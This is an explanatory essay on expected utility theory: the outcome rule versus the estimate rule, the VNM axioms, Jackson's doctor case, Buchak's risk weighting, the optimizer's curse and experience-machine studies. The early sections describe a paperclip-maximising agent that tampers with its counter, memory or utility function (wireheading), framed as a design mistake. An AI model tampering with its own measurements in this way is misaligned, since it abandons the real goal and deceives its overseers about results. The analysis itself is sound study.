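# Do expected-utility maximisers value outcomes or their own expectations?

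## What an expected-utility maximiser computes

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of how to choose when the results of one's acts are uncertain. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. For each act, the agent scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by how probable the act makes that outcome, and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the highest total. People call this "maximising expected utility", but the phrase doesn't settle what the agent wants. It may want the good that the scores measure and use the total only to choose under uncertainty, or it may want the total itself to be high.

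The theory grew out of gambling. In his letters to Fermat, Pascal proposed dividing the stakes of an interrupted game according to each player's average winnings, weighted by probability. Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory* that a problem with averaging money soon emerged. A lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite average payout, yet few people would pay much for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging "utility" instead, meaning the satisfaction a person gets from their total wealth. He thought utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Later theorists let each agent have its own utility function, covering outcomes of any kind, not just money.

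### The parts of the calculation

An outcome is a way the world may turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. If an agent cares how it got its money as well as how much it has, then "£100, honestly earned" and "£100, stolen" are different outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explain that this number measures how much the agent wants the outcome, not pleasure or welfare. For example, a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may give high utility to outcomes that are bad for her. An agent also has credences, which are the probabilities it gives to claims.

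The expected utility of an act a is then a weighted average over outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the agent's credence in outcome o, supposing that it performs act a. Theorists disagree about whether the agent should treat the act as evidence for the outcome or only as a cause of it, but in simple cases both approaches give the same answer.

The expected paperclip maximiser is a stock example in writing about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility function is linear in the number of clips times the seconds each one lasts. Suppose every clip lasts equally long, so that utility is just the number of clips. The agent has two machines and time to run one. The old machine always makes 100 clips. The new one makes 200 with probability 0.6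 and otherwise jams after 10. The old machine has an expected utility of 100, and the new one has 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10 = 124. The agent runs the new machine, although no run of it can yield 124 clips.

### Two rules

A third option is for the agent to spend the day tampering with the counter that reports its stock. If it does, only 5 clips will exist by evening, but the agent will believe there are 1,000. The tampering must also alter the agent's memory of having tampered, or the agent would discount the counter. The agent's choice depends on which of two quantities its program maximises.

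Under the outcome rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility of the resulting world W, judged by its present credences and its present utility function:

choose a to maximise E[U(W) | a]

Under the estimate rule, it chooses the act after which it expects its own later estimate of utility to be highest. Write P′ and U′ for the credences and the utility function the agent will have at some later time, and N for the number it will then compute:

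choose a to maximise E[N | a], where N = Σ P′(w) · U′(w)

The two rules are easy to confuse because both expectations are the present agent's. The term inside the brackets refers to the world in the first rule and to a future calculation in the second.

| Act | Clips made | Expected clips | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New machine | 200 or 10 | 124 | 124 |
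| Tamper with the counter | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |

The two columns agree when the counter is accurate. This agreement follows from the rules of probability whenever the agent expects to keep its utility function and to learn correctly from evidence. The columns differ when the agent tampers with the counter, so an agent that follows the outcome rule runs the new machine, while one that follows the estimate rule tampers.

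JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, describes the contrast as a programming mistake. A designer writes a function that computes the value of the world from the agent's current knowledge, then tells the agent to search for the action that maximises the result it expects when the function is run later. This agent will choose a poor world that it will falsely believe is splendid over a middling one, even though its instructions look like a faithful statement of the goal. The fix is to have the agent apply the same function now, to the outcomes it expects from each action, instead of predicting what the function will return later.

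### Why the yardstick need not be the thing wanted

Utility is a property of outcomes, and expected utility is a property of acts. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1, and the outcome in which she dies has utility 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, so those are the expected utilities of the two acts. Utility and expected utility are both real numbers, but they measure different things. The verb "maximises" can obscure this difference, because a firm that maximises profit wants profit, and readers may wrongly infer that an agent that maximises expected utility must want expected utility.

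The essay then uses the distinction against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants to believe that he is doing well. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached the most importance to that choice. But the importance she attached to the choice is an expected utility, which is a different quantity from the one the philosopher started with. It is a cause of the act inside her head, and it doesn't settle what she was trying to bring about. She has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, and although the imagining is a state of her mind, its object is her son.

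Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts, complicates this by using a single utility function for both acts and outcomes. The utility of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of the ways it might go, so one can say that the agent desires the act with the highest expectation. The distinction between valuing outcomes and valuing expectations then becomes a distinction between basic and derived desires. Someone who wants a hammer to hang a picture will stop wanting it if they learn that the picture is gone. Wanting to run the new machine is derived in the same way, because it depends on beliefs about what the machine will do, while the utility of 200 clips does not.

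The yardstick reading also fits what happens after a gamble. If the new machine jams, the maximiser has 10 clips, and its utility function assigns that outcome 10, not the 124 that was the gamble's expected utility.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

An expected-utility maximiser needs more than a ranking of outcomes to choose under uncertainty. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others doubted that utility had numerical values at all. Choices reveal an order, such as tea over coffee over milk, and any numbers in that order represent it equally well. But different numbers in the same order can favour different choices under uncertainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows with an umbrella. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unburdened has utility 10, carrying the umbrella 5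 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the missing information in preferences between gambles, which they called lotteries. Their theorem of 1944 starts from four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences:

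- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it likes A at least as much as B, it likes a lottery that gives A with some probability and otherwise C at least as much as one that gives B with that probability and otherwise C.

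A further assumption is that only the final chances count, so a lottery whose prize is another lottery is worth the same as a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Some authors list this as an axiom, while others build it into the set-up.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under u. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so u and a·u + b, where a > 0, describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves that u exists and is unique in this sense, and the proof checker Lean has verified both proofs.

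The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the measuring procedure with holiday destinations, and the same procedure works with clips. If no clips have utility 0 and 200 clips have utility 1, the utility of 100 clips is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 100 clips for certain and a gamble that gives 200 clips with probability p and none otherwise. The agent is the linear maximiser of the example if p is 1/2, and is cautious with clips if p is 3/4. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the probabilities; Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that recovers both credences and utilities from preferences.

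Independence is the axiom that bears most on what the agent values. It requires the agent to value a lottery for its prizes, each in proportion to its chance, and not to like a spread of chances for its own sake. Many people do seem to like certainty for its own sake. In a case that Maurice Allais devised, they prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by nothing in both options, so the two preferences together violate Independence, and no utility function over money fits them both.

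*Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) defends the axiom against a related case, in which a parent has one old car to give to one of two children and would rather toss a coin than simply pick. According to the essay, the parent may well care about having tossed a coin, but then the toss is part of the outcome. On this view, a fifty per cent chance is not a feature of the world that anyone could steer towards, and if someone wants to steer towards a probability distribution rather than an outcome, "something has gone terribly wrong".

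This partly supports the yardstick reading, but less than it may seem to. The same reply allows the parent to care about having *believed* the chances to be even, because a belief is a feature of the world. So is an agent's later estimate of how many clips there are. For the agent that follows the estimate rule, we can define a new function U* that gives each world the estimate of U the agent will later compute in it. Maximising the expected later estimate of U is then the same as maximising the expectation of U*. The tampering agent can therefore satisfy every axiom, provided the descriptions of its outcomes include the estimate as well as the clips. The theorem gives no grounds for calling this agent irrational, even though it is bad at maximising paperclips.

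### Is utility a real quantity or a summary?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the axioms support the advice "maximise expected utility" only with the further premise that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function. Whether that premise has any content depends on what utility is. On the realist reading, utility is the strength of an agent's desires, which helps to produce its preferences. On the representational reading, which Buchak calls formalism, the preferences come first, and the utility function is a compact way of writing them down. Buchak notes that for a formalist, telling someone to maximise expected utility can only mean telling them to have preferences that obey the axioms. For a realist, it can also mean that their preferences ought to fit their beliefs and desires. On an intermediate view, preferences partly constitute utility, but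 utility is still psychologically real.

The dispute is ongoing and extends to credence. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, contrasts the view that probabilities are constructions for describing patterns in preference with the view that they represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause preference. A draft paper of the same title argues that different formal theories can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A reader's comment on *Expected utility agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says in engineering terms that any rational agent "can be viewed as" an expected-utility maximiser but need not have a utility function written anywhere inside it.

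For a realist, whether an agent values outcomes or its own estimates depends on how the agent works, so the question has an answer even if the agent never gets access to the counter. For example, JGWeissman's two programs may behave alike for years, but anyone who can read their code can tell them apart from the start.

On the representational reading, the answer depends only on the agent's preferences and on which of them count. U and U* give the same number to every outcome in which the counter is right, so preferences over those outcomes alone cannot distinguish "it wants clips" from "it wants a high estimate". The two functions differ when the counter is wrong, so preferences that also cover those outcomes settle the question. Completeness requires the agent to have these wider preferences, including preferences between gambles that no one will ever offer. They are hard to discover, because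 offering an agent a choice changes its beliefs, if only by adding the belief that it now has the choice. Even an honest test may therefore not reveal how the agent ranked the options beforehand.

### Options that separate the rules

On either reading, the useful evidence comes from options that change the later estimate without a matching change in the world. An agent might interfere with two terms in the formula for N, P′ and U′. It can alter its later credences, P′, directly, for example by planting a false memory, or indirectly, by tampering with its percepts (whatever it receives from its environment, such as the number on the counter). It can also alter its later utility function, U′, so that N is high whatever the agent believes about the clips.

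Writers use "wireheading" for different parts of this range. JGWeissman uses it for an agent arranging to hold a false belief, and calls rewriting the utility function a similar problem. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) reserves the word for subverting evidence or reward from the environment, and treats changes to the utility function separately. It calls agents hedonistic if they judge the future by their later utility function, and realistic if they judge it by their present one and foresee the effects of changing it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would not change its utility function, because if it stopped wanting paperclips it would make fewer of them.

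However, judging a choice by one's later goals does not always look like cheating. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who must order the evening's drinks in advance. When sober, this person prefers one drink to two, but after one drink often wants another. One might argue that the order should suit the desires the person will have while drinking. A paperclip maximiser under the outcome rule would consider its future desires only for their effect on how many clips it makes.

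## A doctor with three drugs: choosing by expectation while caring about results

The outcome rule sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows is not the best one available. Frank Jackson gave the best-known example in 1991, and Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but won't fully cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

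Suppose relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and treat the relief from A as certain. Jill's credence that B is the cure is 1/2, so the expected utilities are:

EU(A) = 80

EU(B) = EU(C) = 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × (−1,000) = −450

Almost everyone who discusses the case agrees that Jill should prescribe A. Yet A is certain not to be the best drug, because either B or C would cure John completely. If Jill chose the drug most likely to be best, she would have to pick B or C, with an even chance of killing him. The exact numbers matter little, since A has the highest expected utility whenever death scores below 60. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, scores death at only −100 and the safe drug at 75, and the safe drug still has the higher expected utility, 75 against 0.

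### What the doctor ought to do

Jackson used the case against an objective view of duty, on which the right act is the one that would in fact have the best results. On that view Jill does wrong by prescribing A, and she knows it beforehand. Jackson objected that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind in some way, and Jill does not know which drug cures. On the rival "prospective" view, she ought to do what is best in the light of her evidence, which usually means the act with the highest expected utility. A third, subjective view holds that an agent ought to do whatever she believes is best. In its simplest form this also fails in Jackson's case, because Jill believes that A is not best. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends a version on which an agent ought to do what she believes is best "in terms of what matters morally", and accepts that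 on this view Hitler acted permissibly if he believed that genocide was best.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman rejects the view that "ought" has several senses. He uses a variant of the case in which drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence favours C. An adviser who knows all this tells her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B and prospectively ought to give C. Jill can give only one drug, and she still doesn't know which "ought" to act on.

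Feldman holds to the objective view and denies that maximising expected utility is any easier. Jill would have to know all her options and their consequences until the end of time to find the act with the best actual results. But to find the act with the highest expected utility, she would have to know every possible outcome of each option, with its value and probability, and then do the arithmetic. A real doctor also has far more than three options. Feldman counts at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, which, with doses and combinations, make millions of possible prescriptions.

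This is a serious objection to expected utility as a procedure that people could carry out in full. It has less force against expected utility as a standard, because we can rank two acts without knowing the total expected utility of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compares this to seeing which of two distant people is taller without knowing the height of either. Jill has no reason to think that A is more likely than B to lead to some remote disaster, so she can leave remote disasters out of the comparison.

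Holly Smith pointed out that the prospective view has a problem too. Suppose Jill's evidence shows which of two drugs is the killer, but she isn't good enough at weighing evidence to see it. Then she knows that the safe drug is not the prospectively best one, yet it still seems she should prescribe it. Mason accepts the example and concludes that the prospective view's advantage over the objective one cannot be that agents can use it.

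### Aiming at good results without aiming at the best

Oddie and Menzies (1992), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value*, hold that expected value is the right guide for an agent whose concern is actual value. We can see how by measuring how far each drug falls short of the best one, which is worth 100 whichever drug it is. A falls short by 20. B falls short by either 0 or 1,100, which averages 550. The act with the smallest expected shortfall is always the one with the highest expected utility, because the value of the best option doesn't depend on which option the agent picks. Jill can therefore prescribe A solely out of concern for how John fares.

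Her response to new evidence would fit this description. If a colleague gave her good evidence that B was the cure, she would prescribe B at once. A harmless test that identified the cure would raise the expected result from 80 to 100, so it would be worth up to 20 to her. Julia Driver argues that we need to explain why more information would be better in such cases, and that what is prospectively best must depend on what is objectively best. Mason replies that we need only say that the outcome would contain more good.

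Mason's own view is the deeper challenge to Oddie and Menzies. Mason holds that morality forbids Jill to take a substantial risk of killing John, so risk is part of what makes an act right or wrong, and the right act is the most rational compromise between goodness and risk. On this view, prescribing A is not a way of doing, approximating or otherwise aiming at what is best. Whether this conflicts with the shortfall calculation depends on Jill's aim. If she aims to perform the top-ranked act, Mason is correct, because A cannot be that act. If she aims at an amount of good, A is sure to come within 20 of the maximum, while B may miss it by 1,100. But Mason is right that caring about the amount of good doesn't settle how much weight a chance of a bad outcome should get, and weighting the outcome by its probability is only one possible answer.

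In Jackson's case there is a fact about what drug B would do. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that for many acts there is no such fact. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it isn't true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Suppose a psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a coin lands heads. Billions of people might die if he connected it, but it isn't true that they would, so a moral theory based only on what would happen doesn't account for what is wrong with the act. Hájek recommends comparing acts by their expected value, as Jackson did. If Hájek is right, the expectation is not always an estimate of a hidden value that the untaken act would actually have had. The agent can still care about the billions of people, since the calculation weights their deaths by 1/2.

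### Nobody receives an expectation

Drug B will either cure John or kill him, and neither outcome has a value of −450. One could fairly ask why someone choosing only once should care about an average.

The traditional answer is that average results tend to approach their expected value over the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a bet that costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, for an expected gain of £0.10. Someone who takes the bet repeatedly fails to make a profit only if 40% or fewer of the tosses land heads. The probability of this is 0.377 over ten tosses, 0.028 over a hundred and less than one in a million over a thousand. The argument also covers decisions that differ, if they are independent and their stakes and probabilities are not too extreme.

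The same lecture notes show how the argument can fail even when the choice is repeated. A startup has a 20% chance of returning ten times the money invested in it and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected return is double the stake. If an investor puts everything into such a startup and reinvests all the proceeds each time, the probability of bankruptcy after ten rounds is about 0.9999999. Expected wealth grows about a thousandfold, but all of it comes from the one-in-ten-million chance that every startup succeeds. If the investor instead invests a fresh £100,000 each year for ten years and never reinvests the winnings, the chance of doing at least as well as someone who kept the money in the bank is 89%, because one success is enough.

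Repeated attempts can also all fail together. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, imagines a rescue plan that works only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd. For someone who doesn't know the digits, the probability of this is about 0.8%, but if any of them is even, every attempt will fail. And the long-run argument doesn't apply to an agent that will only ever make one choice.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, therefore look for arguments that don't depend on repeating the choice many times. They compare saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten lives in expectation but probably saves nobody. One argument reaches the 1% chance through a series of bets with better odds. Many people would give up one certain rescue for a coin toss that saves five people on heads. If they would also give up five certain rescues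 for a coin toss that saves 15, they should prefer a 25% chance of saving 15 to saving one for certain. More steps of this kind lead to a 1% chance of saving 1,000.

Their other main argument has 1,000 castaways and an urn of 100 numbered balls. In the original gamble, everyone lives if ball 1 is drawn. In the second arrangement, each ball has ten people assigned to it, who live if it is drawn. Each castaway still has a 1% chance of rescue, but ten people are sure to live, and saving ten is better than saving one. The argument will persuade those who judge a gamble by each person's chances, but anyone who minds that all 1,000 lives depend on the same ball will deny that the two arrangements are equally good.

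### Caring about the chances themselves

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related difficulty in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a treatment that only one of them can have. It seems better to toss a coin than to give it to Ann outright. But if the two outcomes have the same utility u, the toss has an expected utility of 1/2 × u + 1/2 × u = u, the same as giving it to Ann. Whatever utilities we assign to the two outcomes, the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both, because an average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them.

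The usual reply is to redescribe the outcomes, as in the case of the parent with one old car. "Ann gets it after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "Ann gets it because someone picked her". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this reply but points out that it undermines the von Neumann-Morgenstern method of measuring utility by lotteries. If an outcome includes the fact that no chance process produced it, a lottery that yields that outcome is a contradiction. The method then fails, and the theorem no longer provides a general argument for expected utility. Redescription also risks making the theory empty, since any behaviour maximises expected utility for an agent who wants to behave in just that way. According to the notes, however, we often know independently what people want. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess tournament want to win.

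H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, in *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015), work out what the standard theory takes for granted here. Let G be the claim that Ann gets the treatment, and let V measure how much the agent wants a claim to be true. An agent who knows that the chance of G is x should have credence x in G, a requirement that philosophers call the Principal Principle. Averaging as Jeffrey does then gives:

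V(the chance of G is x) = x · V(G, and its chance was x) + (1 − x) · V(not G, and its chance was x)

An agent is "chance neutral" if, once it knows whether Ann got the treatment, it doesn't care what her chance was. For such an agent, the two values on the right stay the same as x varies, so the value of a chance rises in a straight line with the chance, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not chance neutrality. Diamond's chooser isn't chance neutral, because they value Ann's getting the treatment more if Bob had an even chance of it. They still choose by expectation, using a V that depends on chances as well as results.

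An agent like this cares about probabilities, but not about its own expectation of utility. It wants Ann and Bob to have had equal chances, which is a fact about the coin and the two patients. If the coin were loaded and the agent believed it was fair, the agent would not have what it wanted.

### Weighting the risks differently

Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility theory, and Buchak's is the most developed response to it. Start with the worst outcome a gamble can have, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With outcomes u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

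REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it may not get. The table applies both functions to a version of Allais's problem from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, with utility equal to pounds.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
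|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of £1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 19% chance of £1,200 | 228 | 43.3 |
| £1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% chance of £1,000, 19% of £1,200, 1% of nothing | 1,028 | 987.3 |

In Allais's problem, the risk-weighted agent, like most people, prefers the 19% chance of £1,200 in the upper pair and the certain £1,000 in the lower pair.

This agent would still give John drug A, because B now scores −725. It would reject a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which scores 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, in favour of the certain rescue, which scores 1. It also rejects steps in both of Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's arguments. It will not trade five certain rescues, which score 5, for a coin toss that could save 15 people, which scores 3.75, and it values the rearranged urn at 10 and the original at 0.1.

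An agent who follows Buchak's theory may want nothing except money, or lives saved. On Buchak's account, the risk function r describes how the agent pursues those ends under uncertainty and is not something else it wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead counts "incurred an avoidable risk" as part of the outcome, which restores ordinary expected utility by giving the agent an additional desire. Buchak's agent gives up the Independence axiom, and anyone who finds that axiom compelling will reject her theory for that reason. But if Buchak is right, caring only about outcomes doesn't commit an agent to maximising expected utility.

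### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that an agent who chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The agent will choose the option with the largest error in its favour. On average, that option's estimate is about 1.54, while its true value is 0. With a hundred options, the average gap grows to about 2.5.

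The mistake is to treat the raw estimate as an expectation. A Bayesian agent starts with credences about how good such options usually are and conditionalises on the estimates. If it knows that every option is worth 0, it will ignore the estimates. More typically, the true values also vary, say with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are as large as before. The agent should then halve each estimate, because half of the variance in the estimates is error. The highest of ten raw estimates now averages about 2.18. Halving it gives 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

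Selecting the top option does not bias the corrected figure. Given everything the agent has seen, it should expect the option to be worth 1.09. Learning that the option came top adds no information, since the agent could work that out from the estimates, all of which the figure already takes into account.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 3, and another has an estimate of 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. With the same starting credences, the corrected values are 0.3 and 0.8, so the agent should take the second option, which at first looked worse. An agent that cares about results has good reason to make this correction even though it lowers the highest estimate from 3 to 0.8, while an agent that wanted a high number would have a reason to leave the estimates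 alone.

The correction is only as accurate as the credences it uses. An agent that wrongly thinks excellent options are common will shrink its estimates too little, so its choices will still turn out worse on average than it expects.

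## The offer of a pleasant false belief

Jill's three drugs act on John, and she will find out afterwards how he is. Someone who cares about John's health and someone who cares only about later believing that he is healthy would both prescribe drug A. Their choices would differ if an option could leave them with a false belief about his health.

A reader commenting on Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) described such a choice. Your best friend is dying, and you can have one of two pills. If your friend swallows pill A, he will recover, but the pill will release a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he recovered and is living on another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

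The reader presumes that you will choose pill A, although it means grieving for a man who is alive. Your life would feel better with pill B, so anyone who chooses A wants the friend to live and doesn't just want to believe that he is alive. Another reader suggested a harsher test: would you kill someone for $100 if a drug then erased your memory of it and you could never find out? A person who cared only about their own experiences would accept. People might say they would refuse just to look good, so the test has to be about what they would actually do.

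### The experience machine

Neither reader offered data, but philosophers have surveyed people about a related case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. The case became a standard objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it.

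Most people refuse such an offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to first-year students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. But people can refuse for several reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the offer, such as a worry that the machine might not work.

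Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refused the experience machine because they didn't want to leave the life they already had. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and explains that your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and your whole life so far has been a simulation. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and have the staff remove your memory of the conversation (quoted in Ross 2022, *A Response to The Experience Machine*). De Brigard told different groups of students different things about their real lives.

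| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like their life so far (second study) | 41% |

If contact with reality mattered a great deal to people, most of them should have left for Monaco, but half stayed. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard's explanation is that people value the life they have even if it is entirely virtual. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias". As an example, Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment that randomly rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance, although random assignment should have left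 about half with the reward they liked less.

### Reality or the status quo?

De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. With a group that small, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. As Weijers points out, De Brigard also didn't ask the same students Nozick's original question, so we can't tell how much the reversal changed their answers. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that the reversal also makes the machine the status quo, so any bias towards the status quo now favours the machine. The study is good evidence that familiarity matters to people, but it doesn't show what they would choose if familiarity favoured neither option.

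Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and either way he will believe he is in reality. About 55% of students said the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16% had been willing to enter Nozick's machine themselves.

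Status quo bias accounts for only part of that difference. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) uses intermediate versions of the question to break down the shift of about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from Nozick's wording accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Even if the last two changes both work by reducing status quo bias, they explain only 24 points, and 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris.

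Rowland noticed that Boris's two lives also differ in pleasure, because experiences in the machine are "vastly more enjoyable". Suppose someone scores a life by its pleasure plus a fixed bonus for being real. They will choose the machine if its extra pleasure exceeds the bonus, and reality if the two lives are equally pleasant. To test this, Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant. De Brigard's results fit the same pattern, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

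The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. This defence is reasonable, but the result still can't show how much people value reality, because when both lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose the real one, in case they are wrong.

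People probably value reality partly for the other people in it. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine, so their answers might reflect attachment to those people. Weijers later tested the importance of relationships with two groups of American adults. In the first group, 42% said it would be best for them to enter a machine that offered enhanced versions of the people they loved. The second group was also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were permanently out of reach, and 68% chose the machine.

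Weijers thinks this weakens Nozick's argument, since reality seems much less appealing without loved ones. However, it also suggests that people care about more than their experiences. In both versions, the simulated friends would be at least as enjoyable as the real ones, and the person in the machine would never know the difference. If many people would stay out of the machine only when they could be with their real friends, they want the friends and not just the experience of having them.

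De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals to psychological factors, now risk aversion as well as status quo bias. Both can explain why someone wouldn't enter Nozick's machine. They explain less about Rowland's version, in which both lives are new to Boris and the machine is certain to work, though some people may not have believed that it would. The surveys therefore give evidence of attachment to the status quo and of some concern for reality. Neither fits the view that people want only pleasant experiences. Someone who wanted only those would presumably leave the machine for Monaco, unless they thought their simulated life was more pleasant than a millionaire's.

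These surveys also cover a narrower question than the choice between the two pills. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Someone could answer that the machine would be best for Boris and still choose pill A, because people value things other than their own well-being.

### Does the mind leave room for the world?

There is also an argument that people can value only states of their own minds, whatever they say in surveys. De Blanc presented this argument in order to refute it. He calls a utility function "perception-determined" if it depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is such a function, unlike the number of living humans.

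The argument starts from the fact that the outside world affects your decisions only through your mind. If your friend has died but you haven't heard, you will act just as you would if he were alive. In the language of probability, your mind "screens off" the world from your decision. Once we know the complete state of your mind M, learning the state of the world W tells us nothing more about your decision D:

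P(D | M, W) = P(D | M)

According to this argument, the input to your utility function must be a state of mind, so you can only choose between outcomes by comparing the experiences you expect to have. If you say you would die to save other people, a defender of this view will answer that you must expect enormous satisfaction in your last moments, enough to outweigh the rest of your life.

De Blanc doubts that anyone could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, but his main reply is about the structure of the calculation. He draws your mind as a large box containing the possible futures you are imagining. Each future contains a small box representing your mind in that future. The screening-off premise is about the large box. It means that the whole calculation takes place in your present mind, but the calculation can use any feature of the imagined futures, including how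 many people are alive in them. The conclusion that only experiences count would follow only if the calculation had to use the small boxes, which the premise does not require.

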